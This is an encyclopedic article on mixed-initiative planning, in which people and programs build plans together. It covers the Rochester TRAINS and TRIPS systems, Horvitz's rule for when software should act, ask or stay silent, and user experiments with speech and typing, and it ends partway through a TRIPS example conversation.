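# Mixed-initiative planning systems, from TRAINS and TRIPS to Mars rovers and language-model agents

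## What mixed-initiative planning is and why it arose

Mixed-initiative planning is planning in which a person and a computer program both propose, criticise and change parts of one plan, and either may act next. The person can ask for a route, reject it or redraw it by hand, and the program can suggest a step, point out a conflict or ask what the person meant. Research on the subject took shape in the 1990s, combining artificial intelligence with the study of user interfaces, and its early test problems came mostly from freight and military logistics. From 2004, NASA used such a system to plan the daily activities of two Mars rovers. More recently, some agents built on language models (the technology behind chatbots) have worked in a similar way, showing the user a plan and accepting changes before carrying it out.

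### Plans and planners

A plan is a set of intended actions with their order, timing and resources. In richer systems, it also includes the reasons for the actions. An automated planner is a program that searches for actions that lead from a described starting situation to a stated goal.

A small delivery problem has all the parts of a planning problem. Northport, Midway and Southfield lie along one road, in that order. A truck is in Midway, a crate is in Northport, and the goal is to get the crate to Southfield. The truck can drive to a neighbouring town, load the crate or unload it. For each action, the planner has a description of what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. For example, loading requires the truck and crate to be in the same town, and afterwards the crate is aboard the truck.

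The planner begins with the starting situation and tries every action possible there. Driving north makes loading possible, but driving south doesn't help. The planner skips any situation it has already reached and continues until it meets the goal. The resulting plan has five steps: drive to Northport, load, drive to Midway, drive to Southfield, unload. Only 12 situations can arise here (the truck in one of three towns, the crate in one of three towns or aboard), so almost any search method will work. With 20 towns, four trucks and ten crates, there are about 10^19 situations, and much planning research is about how to find a plan while examining only a tiny fraction of them.

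Those five steps don't record why the truck goes north first. Polyak and Tate argue that a planner should store this rationale explicitly, including what causes what, which parts depend on which, and what somebody decided. The rationale matters when someone has to change the plan. If a colleague has already brought the crate to Midway, a reader who knows that the truck is going north only to fetch it can remove the trip.

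### Why push-button planning disappointed

For decades the usual planner was a black box that took in a description of the problem and produced a finished plan. By the 1990s such planners had handled realistic problems in demonstrations, but few organisations had adopted them. Part of the trouble was that the planners relied on assumptions that don't hold in real haulage. As Allen, Schubert and Ferguson (1997) point out in *Planning in Complex Worlds via Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, most of them assumed that only one action happens at a time and that the description of an action covers everything it changes.

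Even with a better description of actions, nobody could have supplied the rest of the planner's input. The Rochester researchers observed that logistics and military command involve far too much data, that most of it is irrelevant, and that the relevant part becomes clear only as the plan develops. Goals also emerge during planning. A dispatcher may remember that the warehouse shuts at four only after seeing that the crate will reach Southfield at five. Many decisions also rest on judgement that users can't put into numbers, so the program has no measure for choosing the plan they would prefer.

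Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens gave three reasons why such a fact may be missing from a program's model of a problem. The modellers may forget it until they see a "solution" that violates it. The program's formal language may be unable to express it. Or it may be so particular that writing down all its variations would be impractical. Their remedy was to let the operator add a constraint on the spot and request a revised solution.

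People planning without a program also do badly, but because they can't keep thousands of details straight. In the preface to *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, the meeting where Kirkpatrick's paper appeared, Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan (2005) described planning by large teams of trained experts as slow, expensive and error-prone, and said that it scales poorly.

Allen and colleagues thought that even a much stronger planner would still need a person, and their argument still holds up. Some of the obstacles of their day were computational. When they tested programs for reasoning about time, the more expressive ones broke down at around 500 time periods, and the team wanted to handle tens of thousands. Faster machines and better algorithms help with that. But even a perfect route-finder needs to be given some idea of which route a person wants, and if that person can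 work it out only by looking at candidate routes, the conversation is part of the planning.

Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott set out what such a partnership would involve in *Issues in the Development of Human-Computer Mixed-Initiative Planning* (1996), which came out of American research on military logistics. They thought people better at framing the task, gathering the relevant information, estimating uncertain quantities and reasoning about space. Machines were better at systematic search, at problems with many interacting constraints and at managing large amounts of data. The difficulties start when two such unlike planners share one plan:

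- They have to coordinate the search, or the program will spend its time on options that the person has already ruled out.
- They need a form of the plan that both can use, although a dispatcher may think of "the morning run" where the program stores a list of timed actions.
- Both revise the plan, sometimes at once, and something has to merge the versions.
- Estimates will be wrong, so the plan has to allow for uncertainty.
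- Each has to tell the other enough, at a moment when the other can use it.

Burstein and McDermott also put learning on their list. A program that receives the same correction every week ought to stop needing it.

For a long time, researchers asserted the benefits of joint planning more than they measured them. Kirkpatrick and his co-authors complained that most evaluations tried to show that a mixed-initiative system *can* help, but not when or by how much. Ferguson and colleagues conceded that few successful systems had reached the field by 2005.

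### What it means to have the initiative

The term "mixed-initiative" goes back to SCHOLAR, a program for teaching the geography of South America that Jaime Carbonell described in 1970. Other teaching programs of the time led the pupil through a fixed series of prepared screens. SCHOLAR used a network of stored facts to make up its own questions and to answer the pupil's, so the pupil could interrupt the lesson to ask something.

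An exchange is mixed-initiative when either participant can decide what it is about, not just when they take turns. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) gives the example of a telephone ordering system that asks a caller what size of pizza he wants, and he replies that he would like sausage. A rigid system would stall, but this one notes the topping, asks about the size again and later skips its question about toppings. The caller briefly had the initiative when he changed the subject from size to toppings.

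Chu-Carroll and Brown, in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997), distinguished task initiative, which is control over what is done next on the problem, from dialogue initiative, which is control over the conversation. A participant can take the dialogue initiative by asking a question that the other must answer, for example. In their railway examples, one participant proposes sending a boxcar to Corning via Dansville, and the other objects that an engine is already using that track. By objecting, the second participant takes the dialogue initiative, since the two must now deal with the objection, but leaves the first to find another way. If the second had added "go through Bath instead", they would have taken the task initiative as well.

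They applied these labels to 1,042 turns of recorded rail-planning conversations, in which one person played the manager and another the computer system. The manager held both kinds of initiative in 70% of turns. In another 26%, the person playing the system led the conversation while the manager still led the task, a difference that a single notion of initiative would have missed. The labels are harder to apply than the boxcar example suggests. Agreement among three coders, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for dialogue initiative and only 0.57 for task initiative. Chu-Carroll and Brown also built a model that predicts who will lead next from cues such as a silence, a faulty proposal or the words "Any suggestions?". It predicted dialogue initiative correctly 87.8% of the time and task initiative 99.1% of the time. The task result is a little less impressive than it looks,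 since always predicting the manager would have been correct about 96% of the time.

James Allen, who led the Rochester work, sorted systems by how much initiative the program may take. His scheme appeared in 1999 in a set of three essays, *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, by Allen, Horvitz and Guinn, and it has four levels, which the delivery problem can illustrate:

- Unsolicited reporting: while the dispatcher is busy with tomorrow's loads, the program announces that the bridge at Midway has closed.
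- Starting a subdialogue: the dispatcher types "send the truck north" and the program asks which truck.
- Fixed division of subtasks: the dispatcher always decides which crates travel, and the program always chooses the roads.
- Negotiated initiative: the program offers to replan Thursday while the dispatcher deals with the bridge, and the dispatcher accepts or keeps Thursday.

Researchers still study negotiated initiative. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a person and a robot each propose in ordinary language who should do a step, and either may decline.

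Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, trace Allen's levels to an older habit of grading machines from manual to fully autonomous, which they think misleads designers. If a program filters the list of options a person chooses from, and the person has no other way to learn what the options were, it is unclear which of them is really deciding, even though the program's role looks modest. They also object to assigning subtasks as if the rest of the work stayed the same, because automating one part changes what the people around it have to do. The criticism applies more to Allen's ranking than to his categories, since reporting a closed bridge and asking which truck are different behaviours whichever counts as "higher".

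### When a program should act, ask or stay silent

A program that may take the initiative needs a rule for when to do so. In the late 1990s, interface researchers disagreed about whether software should act on the user's behalf at all. Marti Hearst, introducing the essays by Allen and colleagues, described the dispute as one between total automation and user control. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft proposed a way to combine elements of both.

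Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked with LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. Each response has one value if the user has the goal in question and another if not. Writing *p* for the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of a response is

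*p* × (value if the user has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (value if not),

and the program picks the response with the highest result.

Suppose a road closes and a planning program that could reroute a truck estimates the probability *p* that the dispatcher wants a detour. The values below are invented examples on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | Detour wanted | Detour not wanted | Expected utility |
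|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute the truck | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9*p* |
| Ask the dispatcher | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1*p* |
| Stay silent | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.9*p* |

Silence and asking score the same when 1 − 0.9*p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, which gives *p* = 0.3. Asking and rerouting score the same at *p* = 0.75. The program therefore stays silent below 0.3, asks between 0.3 and 0.75, and reroutes the truck above 0.75. At *p* = 0.6, asking scores 0.76, rerouting 0.64 and silence 0.46, so the program asks. In Chu-Carroll and Brown's terms, it takes the dialogue initiative but leaves the task initiative unchanged.

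The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz gives the example of a large screen, on which an unwanted calendar window does less harm. A good undo command does the same for a planner. If the dispatcher can reverse an unwanted detour with one click, the value of that outcome might rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The threshold for acting then drops from 0.75 to 0.5, so at *p* = 0.6 the program should go ahead without asking. The threshold rises when the dispatcher is busy with other work.

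The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. LookOut answered a narrow question, learned from about 1,000 sorted messages, and let users set the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz reported data on how long users read a message before they wanted help, but no comparison of people working with and without the program. A planning system has a harder job, because it must estimate the probability of a goal that the dispatcher may not yet have formed. Another of Horvitz's principles helps here, which is that an unsure system should do less, but do it correctly. If LookOut could not find an exact date in a message, it opened the likely week and left the rest to the user.

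### Three questions to ask of any system

Who takes the initiative may differ between the task and the conversation, and it may change between building the plan and carrying it out. For example, a program can ask many questions while leaving every decision to the person, or it can make most of the decisions without saying anything.

Plan visibility is how well the user can see the plan and understand why it takes the form it does. A list of steps shows the plan but not the reasons for it. According to *Representational Issues for Real-world Planning Systems*, a summary of a workshop of researchers and practitioners, users generally want several plans to choose from and need to understand the reasons behind a plan as well as its content.

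Changing one part of a plan can disrupt the rest. Suppose the dispatcher delays the truck's departure from Northport by two hours, and the same truck has a second job at Midway that afternoon. The program could move the second job, refuse the delay, flag the clash and wait, or give no warning and let the job fail. It could also replan from scratch and return a valid plan that the dispatcher no longer recognises. Kirkpatrick and his co-authors describe the same problem at an airport, where staff first assign gates as if every flight will land on time. When flights are delayed, staff need a schedule that absorbs the delays and keeps the other aircraft at their original gates as far as possible.

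## Planning by conversation in TRAINS

TRAINS was a project at the University of Rochester to build a planning assistant that people could talk to. To find out what such an assistant would have to understand, James Allen, George Ferguson and their colleagues recorded pairs of people planning freight shipments on a small railway. One person in each pair, the manager, had a problem to solve and a map. The other played the assistant and had a fuller map. The assistants didn't pretend to be machines, so the recordings show the kind of conversation that an ideal program could hold.

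The published recordings, the Linguistic Data Consortium's *TRAINS Dialog Corpus*, contain 98 conversations among 34 speakers on 20 problems, about six and a half hours of speech. One problem was to get a tanker of orange juice to Avon and a boxcar of bananas to Corning by 3 p.m., according to the University of Rochester's *Details on Annotated TRAINS dialogs*. Seven pairs worked on it. Their conversations lasted from two and a quarter minutes to more than six and a half, according to the list of recordings in the university's *TRAINS spoken dialogue transcriptions*.

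### What people say when they plan together

Allen and colleagues took one hour of these conversations and sorted what the speakers said by purpose. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Purpose | Share |
|---|---|
| Evaluating and comparing options | 25% |
| Suggesting courses of action | 23% |
| Establishing the state of the world | 13% |
| Clarifying or confirming what someone said | 13% |
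| Discussing how to go about the problem | 10% |
| Summarising courses of action | 10% |
| Identifying problems and alternatives | 7% |

Only the 23% corresponds to what an automated planner does, which is add or refine actions in a plan. Even a perfect planner could not handle about three quarters of the conversation. The count was informal and covers a single hour, so the exact percentages don't matter much, but the gap is too wide to be explained by how the sentences were classified. Allen and colleagues expected the share spent on evaluating options to rise when one partner was a computer, since a computer can run more and larger comparisons.

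The team had already noticed something similar in earlier recordings, made in 1991. Chu-Carroll and Brown took the turns they labelled for initiative from these recordings. In more than thirteen hours of conversation, no speaker conveyed a plan simply by listing its actions in order. Speakers named the overall goal, picked a smaller goal to work on, mentioned an important action or a useful fact, objected to a proposal, or asked what the other person meant. They never mentioned many of the details, yet both speakers took them as agreed.

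One of those conversations appears in Traum, Allen and colleagues, in *Integrating Natural Language Understanding and Plan Reasoning in the TRAINS-93 Conversation System*. The manager begins with the goal, a boxcar of oranges in Bath by 8 a.m. She then reasons aloud that they need a boxcar in Corning, checks that Corning has oranges, observes that the boxcar needs an engine, and points out that there is one at Avon. Only then, about halfway through, does she give the moves: take the engine from Avon to Dansville, pick up the boxcar, go on to Corning, load the oranges and continue to Bath. (The transcript doesn't give the manager's sex; "she" is for convenience.)

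That sequence of moves, though close to a list, would have been of little use at the start of the conversation. Neither person could have listed the moves then, because the manager knew the goal and the assistant knew more about the railway. A bare list would also have left out the reasons for the moves, which the assistant needs in order to check or replace a move.

### A plan as an argument

Ferguson and Allen proposed storing the reasons along with the actions by treating a plan as an argument. Their 1994 paper on the idea was reprinted by Allen and colleagues in the project's final report. The argument is that if certain people do certain things under certain conditions, the goal will come about. Someone who doubts the plan can attack the argument, and someone else can then attack that objection.

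The definitions are short:

- An argument step is a pair, written Φ → *p*, in which Φ is a set of statements and *p* is a single statement. It means that Φ gives some reason to believe *p*, without guaranteeing it.
- The premises of the step are the statements in Φ.
- The conclusion of the step is *p*.
- An argument is a set of steps, in which the conclusion of one can serve as a premise of another. It starts from statements that it takes for granted and ends at the goals.
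- Two steps conflict if their conclusions can't both be true.
- An argument defeats another if the two conflict and it is at least as specific, which means that at the point of conflict its premises logically imply the other's.
- An argument is undefeated if every argument that conflicts with it is itself defeated.

Under the specificity rule, the argument that takes more into account is preferred. For example, "He turned the key, so the car started" is a reasonable argument, but "He turned the key and the battery was flat, so the car didn't start" is preferred because it uses the same premise and adds another.

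In Ferguson and Allen's example, two planners, A and B, must get medical supplies to a port and onto a cargo ship that leaves sometime between 4:00 and 6:00. A train would bring the supplies at 5:00. A truck would bring them at 3:00 but costs three times as much. A suggests the train. B objects that the ship might leave at 4:00. A replies that it might not leave until 6:00, and B then suggests the truck.

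| Proposal or objection | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: use the train | The train leaves now, so the supplies are at the port at 5:00. Someone loads them then, so they get onto the ship. | B's objection defeats it |
| B: the ship may have gone | The ship leaves at 4:00, so it isn't at the port at 5:00, so loading fails. | Standoff with A's reply |
| A: the ship may still be there | The ship leaves at 6:00, so it is at the port at 5:00, so loading works. | Standoff with B's objection |
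| B: use the truck | The truck leaves now, so the supplies are at the port at 3:00. Someone loads them then, so they get onto the ship. | Undefeated |

A's opening proposal assumes only that the supplies are at the port and that someone tries to load them. B's objection includes both premises and adds that the ship isn't there, so it is more specific and defeats the proposal. A's reply also includes a premise about the ship, but assumes a different departure time. Neither of these two arguments is more specific than the other, so neither is undefeated. This is the right result because nobody knows when the ship will leave. The truck arrives an hour before the earliest possible departure, so B's objection doesn't apply to it.

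A conventional planner can't apply an action until all of the action's preconditions hold, so it couldn't represent A's opening proposal, which ignores one. Ferguson and Allen instead gave each action a family of rules. Under the weakest rule for loading, an attempt to load is some reason to believe that loading happens. Stronger rules add the conditions that the supplies are at the port, that the ship is there, or both. The proposal to use the train then counts as a weak argument, and the program can work out what is wrong with it. People often make incomplete or mistaken proposals, and a program that can represent only correct plans can't discuss them.

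Under these definitions, defeat depends on specificity and not on cost, so the truck is undefeated even at three times the price. A could still reasonably reply that the supplies can go tomorrow. Ferguson and Allen allowed for further comparisons of cost or time, but pointed out that there is no single measure of a plan's worth, since A may care mostly about the budget and B about the delay. Whether an argument is undefeated also depends on how much information the program has and how long it has searched for objections. Ferguson and Allen acknowledged that their definition of an undefeated argument is somewhat circular, and they left the harder cases to other work on this kind of reasoning.

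### TRAINS-93

TRAINS-93 was the fourth prototype in a series that began in 1990. Its plan reasoner treated a plan as an argument that the goal would be achieved. The system could reply suitably to a lightly edited version of the manager's lines from the oranges conversation and build a plan that a simulated railway could carry out.

Traum and colleagues used that conversation to show how the plan and the language depend on each other. When the manager says "there are oranges at Corning", she might be passing on a fact, asking whether it is true, or suggesting that they use those oranges. The program listed these interpretations, and the plan reasoner tested which fitted the plan so far. To add a suggestion to the plan, the plan reasoner looked for a chain of actions that connected it to the goal and added the whole chain. If it found several ways to connect the suggestion, or had to search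 beyond a set depth, the program could ask the manager what she meant.

The manager's suggestions also made planning easier. For many hard problems, finding a solution takes far more work than checking one. Even for a simple shipment, a planner working alone faces many choices, often with no good basis for making them, and many of the options lead to poor or unworkable plans. Each suggestion from the manager removes some of those choices. A person can therefore help even when the program could describe the problem completely, not only when the person knows things the program doesn't.

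According to *The TRAINS project* (1994), the team built each year's system around a dialogue chosen to illustrate particular aspects of the research. Handling the whole dialogue was a hard test of a theory of language, because the program had to get every step right without shortcuts. But it showed little about whether a stranger could use the early prototypes, because strangers don't follow the script.

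### How TRAINS-95 turned speech into routes

With TRAINS-95 the team reversed its priorities. It picked the simplest task that still needed two partners and tried to make the program usable by anyone, in speech, at close to normal conversational speed. The task no longer involved freight. The manager saw a map of cities and rail lines, mostly in the north-eastern United States, with engines in some of the cities, and had to find efficient routes to bring an engine to each of a few destinations. Bad weather, track repairs or heavy traffic could add five hours to a journey through a city, and neither partner knew of these delays in advance.

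The team had to give up a good deal of the earlier machinery. General methods for working out a speaker's plan were too slow for live conversation, so TRAINS-95 used sets of rules in order of priority, together with methods written specially for finding routes. In one recorded session the manager opened with "Okay. Let's take a train from Detroit to Washington." The program dealt with it as follows:

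1. The speech recogniser, Sphinx-II from Carnegie Mellon University, turned the sound into "okay let's see contain from Detroit to Washington".
2. A correction program changed "see" to "send". It left "contain" as it was.
3. The parser, which analyses grammar and meaning, divided the words into speech acts. A speech act is what a person does by saying something, such as confirming, rejecting or requesting. The parser found a confirmation ("okay"), a stretch that it couldn't interpret, and the mention of a route from Detroit to Washington.
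4. The next component interpreted these in context. The conversation had only just begun, so there was nothing to confirm, and the component dropped the "okay" along with the garbled stretch. The route could be a new goal. An engine was standing in Detroit, which made that plausible.
5. The problem solver, which handled requests to extend or change the plan, passed the goal to the domain reasoner, the component that knew the map and could find routes.
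6. The domain reasoner couldn't find a route that long, so the program asked the manager which way to go.

The correction program borrowed a method from machine translation. Given the recogniser's output *o*, it looked for the word sequence *s* that maximised

P(*o* | *s*) × P(*s*).

P(*s*) is the probability that a manager would say *s*, which the team estimated from transcripts of earlier sessions. P(*o* | *s*) is the probability that the recogniser would turn *s* into *o*, estimated from its past mistakes. The program used both to infer that "to try" was probably "to Detroit". Such corrections were necessary because the team had deliberately chosen a ready-made recogniser trained on airline bookings. Its vocabulary of about 3,000 words included some that were irrelevant to planning train routes, such as "Riyadh" and "movie".

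The domain reasoner's failure in the last step was also deliberate. Allen and colleagues could easily have written a route finder that solved the whole problem as soon as the manager stated the destinations. They limited theirs to segments of fewer than four hops between cities and made it choose at random among the routes it found. They argued that nobody was likely to build a perfect reasoner for a realistic problem, so a test of collaboration should include a partner with real weaknesses. This is a fair way to study conversation, but the managers in TRAINS-95 spent much of their effort making up for a built-in defect, and the system can't show whether people would still have much to contribute if the planner were good.

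Allen and colleagues thought that even a perfect planner would need a person to show it what was wanted. They admitted that this argument is weaker for TRAINS-95, where the only possible goal is to get the engines to their destinations. It applies better to problems like the one with the medical supplies, where A and B disagree about what a day's delay is worth.

### Proposing a draft early

From the recordings the team worked out a model of joint planning as a loop of four steps, and built a simple version of it into TRAINS-95:

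- Focus: settle which goal or part of a goal to work on.
- Gather constraints: collect requirements, preferences, resources and background facts.
- Instantiate: produce a complete solution for that goal as soon as the program can do so efficiently.
- Criticise, correct or accept: if either partner finds fault, return to gathering constraints. If not, choose a new focus.

Planners since the 1970s had alternated between expanding a plan and criticising it, so most of the loop was familiar. The new part was how early TRAINS-95 proposed a solution. Many planners followed a strategy called least commitment, which puts off each decision until something forces it, so that the program doesn't have to undo its own choices. Such a planner might record that an engine has to get from Atlanta to Syracuse and leave the route open while it worked on the rest of the plan. TRAINS-95 filled in a full route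 at once and put it on the map, even when it had little information about what the manager wanted. Allen and colleagues called this "look then leap", in contrast to "wait and see".

Their reason was that people find it easier to criticise a definite proposal than to discuss an abstract one. They compared this to a committee starting a new policy from a "straw man", a draft that nobody expects to keep. A manager who couldn't have said beforehand that she wanted to avoid Cincinnati can say so when she sees a route running through it. Seeing a draft helps people state the preferences that, as the Rochester team had argued, nobody can collect in advance.

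TRAINS-95 handled unclear speech similarly. If a sentence could mean two things, the program usually picked one meaning, acted on it, and left the manager to object if it was wrong. In Horvitz's terms, the team was counting on wrong actions being easy to reverse. That requires the program to understand the manager's objection.

The strategy also works only if the manager can understand the draft. A manager can understand a route on a map at a glance, but needs longer for a plan with hundreds of timed actions. Allen and colleagues wrote that the approach would have to change as plans became larger and more detailed, and that drawing a huge graph of the plan wouldn't be enough.

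### A conversation with a correction

A session that Allen and colleagues printed in full shows how the manager and the program plan in turns. The manager says he needs to get to Detroit, Syracuse and Montreal, and the program highlights the three cities. He asks to send the trains from Chicago to Detroit. The program draws a route through Toledo, then reports that bad weather there will add five hours. It reports the delay because the manager has not said whether time matters. He accepts the delay, which settles the route, and moves on to the journey from Atlanta to Syracuse.

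Here the program has no draft route and asks the manager for one. The manager tells it to go via Charleston and Pittsburgh. The program draws a line that also passes through Cincinnati, and warns that construction is delaying traffic there. This time the manager isn't satisfied and says "let's go via Charleston and Buffalo instead". The program draws a new route and reports no delay. The manager approves it, asks for a route from Philadelphia to Montreal, approves that too and finishes.

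In his short correction, the manager doesn't name the route he is changing, its start or its end, or say that Cincinnati was the problem. The program has to work out that "instead" refers to the route it has just drawn, that Atlanta and Syracuse stay as they are, and that Buffalo replaces Pittsburgh. In the general procedure Allen and colleagues describe, the domain reasoner identifies the route that the new requirement belongs to and adds the requirement to it. If necessary, it drops softer requirements, such as a preference for avoiding busy cities. It then looks for a route that meets the remaining requirements, preferably changing the existing plan as little as possible. MAPGEN later applied the same aim to the timing of a rover's activities.

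The manager keeps the task initiative nearly throughout, deciding which engine goes where and in what order to take the problems. The program sometimes leads the conversation, volunteering two warnings and asking one question, but it contributes to the plan only by drawing routes between cities he has named. The manager can see each whole route but not why the program chose it, and often there is no reason to show because the route finder picks at random.

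In other sessions the program coped with much worse input. The manager who wanted the train from Detroit to Washington soon rejected the route on the map with a sentence that began "No" and ended "via Cincinnati". The recogniser turned "No" into "Now" and "Cincinnati" into something like "Albany". Taken literally, the result meant that she approved the old route and wanted another train from Detroit. But in the current plan the only engine at Detroit had already left for Washington, so the problem solver treated the sentence as a correction. It had no usable new requirement, so it assumed that she disliked the delays it had just reported, and drew a route around them. She accepted this and gave up on Cincinnati. The program produced a route she could use despite the recognition errors because it checked the sentence against the state of the plan.

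### The experiment with speech and typing

To see how well this worked for newcomers, the team recruited 16 computer science undergraduates. None had used TRAINS-95, and only five had used any speech recognition system. Each watched a tutorial of about two and a half minutes, practised for a few minutes and then did five route-planning tasks. The students alternated between speaking and typing for the first four tasks, with half starting with each, and could choose either for the fifth. The team measured how long each student took to reach a plan, and judged the plan by how long the engines would take to travel the routes.

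The students completed 73 of the 80 tasks, which Allen and colleagues suspected was a record for inexperienced users of an AI planning system. On average, a problem took 68% as long by speech as by keyboard, and the plans were of similar quality. Speech was faster even though the recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong, compared with a 5% error rate from typing mistakes. A language model built from the team's own recordings would have lowered the recogniser's error rate to about 20%, but the team accepted the extra errors to put the rest of the system under strain. Twelve of the 16 students chose speech for the last task.

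Speech was quicker on average, but all seven failures came in spoken tasks. Each student spoke in two of the first four tasks and 12 students spoke in the fifth, which makes 44 spoken tasks and 36 typed ones. Students therefore failed 16% of the spoken tasks and none of the typed ones. If the method of input had made no difference, all seven failures would have landed among the spoken tasks only about 1% of the time. Seven different students failed, and each of the five tasks had at least one failure, so neither a single confused student nor a single difficult task explains the result.

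Four of the failures followed the same course. The program proposed an inefficient route and the student rejected it, but recognition errors led the program to treat the rejection as an acceptance. The student went on trying to repair the route, while the program interpreted each further instruction as a request to extend it from its end, so the route grew past the city where it should have stopped. Proposing early and relying on correction is weak at this point, because a wrong draft is harmless only if the program recognises the rejection. When it doesn't, the student's corrections make the plan worse.

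In the other three, the student misread what the program had done and ended the session believing that all the engines would reach their destinations. The problem here was plan visibility. The routes were on the screen, but the student still had to compare them with the destinations in the instructions, and three people got that wrong even with only a few routes to check.

Allen and colleagues acknowledged that the task in the experiment was very simple and that it remained to be seen whether people would do as well on a harder one. Much of the program's ability to guess what people meant came from methods that worked only for routes between cities, so its success might owe more to the choice of task than to the general theory of dialogue behind it. The researchers admitted that they found this objection hard to answer, but argued that if nobody could build a working system for a simple task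 by any available means, there was little hope for more general methods.

The experiment also compared only speech with typing, and both groups of tasks used the same assistant. No student planned the routes alone with a map and a pencil, or used a route finder without the handicap. The results therefore don't show that beginners planned better with TRAINS-95 than without it, but they do show that beginners could plan with it after a few minutes' practice. Few if any other planning systems of the time could be learned that quickly.

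### What TRAINS-96 added

TRAINS-96 gave the railway realistic distances and travel times and made routes easier to modify. Much of the work went into the problem solver. *The Design and Implementation of the TRAINS-96 System* (Ferguson, Allen and colleagues, 1996) reports that it stored the goals as a hierarchy and attached each route to the goal it served, so it could replace a route and keep the goal. It also kept a history of the plan so the manager could undo changes.

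The new problem solver tested each possible reading of a request before changing anything, and returned two scores. The recognition score showed how sensible the request would be at that point in the plan, and the answer score showed whether the program could carry it out. If the manager asks for a route from Detroit to Washington and the route finder fails, the two scores let the program identify the route finder as the obstacle, since the request itself made sense. With only one score, the program might interpret the failure as a misunderstanding and look for another meaning.

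The designers also separated extending a route from modifying it, two operations that had become confused in the four failed sessions. Suppose the plan has a route from Chicago to Montreal and the manager mentions Albany as a destination. Extending the route means continuing from Montreal to Albany, while modifying it means dropping Montreal and going from Chicago to Albany. The program can now clearly represent either intention, but it still has to work out from the manager's words which one she means.

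In November 1996 the team tested the new version with 16 people, mostly undergraduates. *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation* (Stent and Allen, 1997) reports on 64 of the conversations, excluding each person's first, which was treated as practice. Not counting those in which the system crashed, 17 ended with at least one goal unmet. This 27% rate isn't directly comparable with the 16% for speech in TRAINS-95, partly because the experimenters switched off some of the error-handling in about half of the tasks to measure its effect.

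In six of the 17 failed conversations, the manager never met all the goals. In seven, the manager met every goal at some point but then lost one or more while changing routes. In the other four, the manager wrongly believed that the plan was complete, as three students had with TRAINS-95. After the experiment, the team changed the map so that the outline of a train marked each engine's destination.

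Those seven people had a working plan and damaged it by trying to improve it. The goal hierarchy should have helped, since it recorded the purpose of each route, but recording the goals doesn't by itself prevent a change that defeats one of them. Undo could have restored the earlier plan if the manager noticed the damage and the program interpreted the request correctly. The plans had three engines and three destinations. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledged that the task was still very simple and made a harder one their top priority. They took it up in TRIPS, the successor to TRAINS.

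## Building and comparing whole plans in TRIPS

The team took up a harder task with TRIPS, The Rochester Interactive Planning System, which Ferguson and Allen introduced in *TRIPS* (1998). In a typical problem, a hurricane is approaching the fictitious island of Pacifica, and the manager must get the population to one of its cities, from which they can leave. She has several kinds of vehicle, such as trucks and helicopters, and may have to consider the weather or limits on time and cost. A plan in TRAINS-95 was little more than a route for each engine, whereas moving one group of people on Pacifica involves getting vehicles to them, loading, travelling and unloading, and other groups may need the same vehicles.

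Ferguson and Allen (2000) explain in *The Pacifica Domain* that an evacuation also suits experiments. It is easy to tell when a plan is complete and to measure its quality by how long it takes or which constraints it breaks. Researchers can make the problem harder by adding people or changing the vehicles and roads. TRIPS couldn't solve a difficult enough evacuation alone, so the team no longer had to deliberately weaken a reasoner, as it had in TRAINS-95.

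Ferguson and Allen (1999), in a demonstration paper also called *TRIPS*, list five domain reasoners: a planner, a route finder, a scheduler, a knowledge base that recorded what was true at each time, and a fast simulator that ran plans forward to look for problems. As in TRAINS, a problem solver linked the conversation to these reasoners, choosing which to call and combining their results.

The team found that revising a plan mattered more than planning from scratch. Even if a manager knew exactly what she wanted, a complete solution would have taken too long, so the team could realistically hope only for an approximate plan that she and the program could improve. The planner sometimes failed to find a plan when one existed, but its designers accepted this as long as it could check and extend a plan that the manager suggested.

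### Four levels of one plan

Allen and Ferguson (2002), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, describe the screen during an evacuation. A map shows the routes so far, and a timeline shows the current plan. One chart lists where people are still waiting, and another shows when each vehicle is available. The screen also displays the speech recogniser's transcript of the manager's last command, so she can check it for errors. Several managers using TRAINS had believed that an unfinished plan was complete. The chart of waiting people should make that mistake less likely, though Allen and Ferguson don't report whether it did.

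Behind the display, TRIPS stored each plan at four levels:

- Objectives: what the manager wants to achieve, divided into smaller objectives.
- Abstract plan: the tasks that would achieve the objectives, with the constraints on them and the links by which one task makes another possible. Many concrete plans can fit one abstract plan.
- Straw plan: one of those concrete plans, with definite vehicles, routes and times.
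- Expected scenario: the predicted state of the world before, during and after the plan, including outside events.

The map and charts come mostly from the straw plan, which serves the same purpose as the early drafts in TRAINS-95. The manager's reaction usually adds a constraint to the objectives or the abstract plan, and the program then uses these to make a new straw plan. Storing the levels separately lets the program distinguish her requirements from its own choices. If she asks for a truck and the program picks truck two, it can later switch to truck three without contradicting her.

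The manager could see far more of the plan than in TRAINS, but the displays mainly showed what would happen and when. None of them showed the links between tasks, which explain much of why the plan was structured as it was.

### A conversation turn by turn

Allen and Ferguson illustrate the system with an invented conversation they call "somewhat whimsical". They list the manager's 12 requests and the type of operation behind each, and ask the reader to imagine TRIPS responding with a modified plan every time. The last column below contains what the screen would show, inferred from their description of it.

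| Turn | The manager's request | What the program does | What the screen would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the people from Exodus to Delta as soon as possible | The problem solver adds an objective, the planner divides it into tasks and the scheduler sets times | A first route and timeline |
| 2 | Use a helicopter | The problem solver refines the objective and the planner works out the tasks again | A flight from Exodus to Delta |
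| 3 | Use a helicopter from Bath instead | The planner replaces the helicopter | A flight that starts from Bath |
| 4 | Scratch that | The problem solver restores the previous state from its history | The earlier helicopter again |
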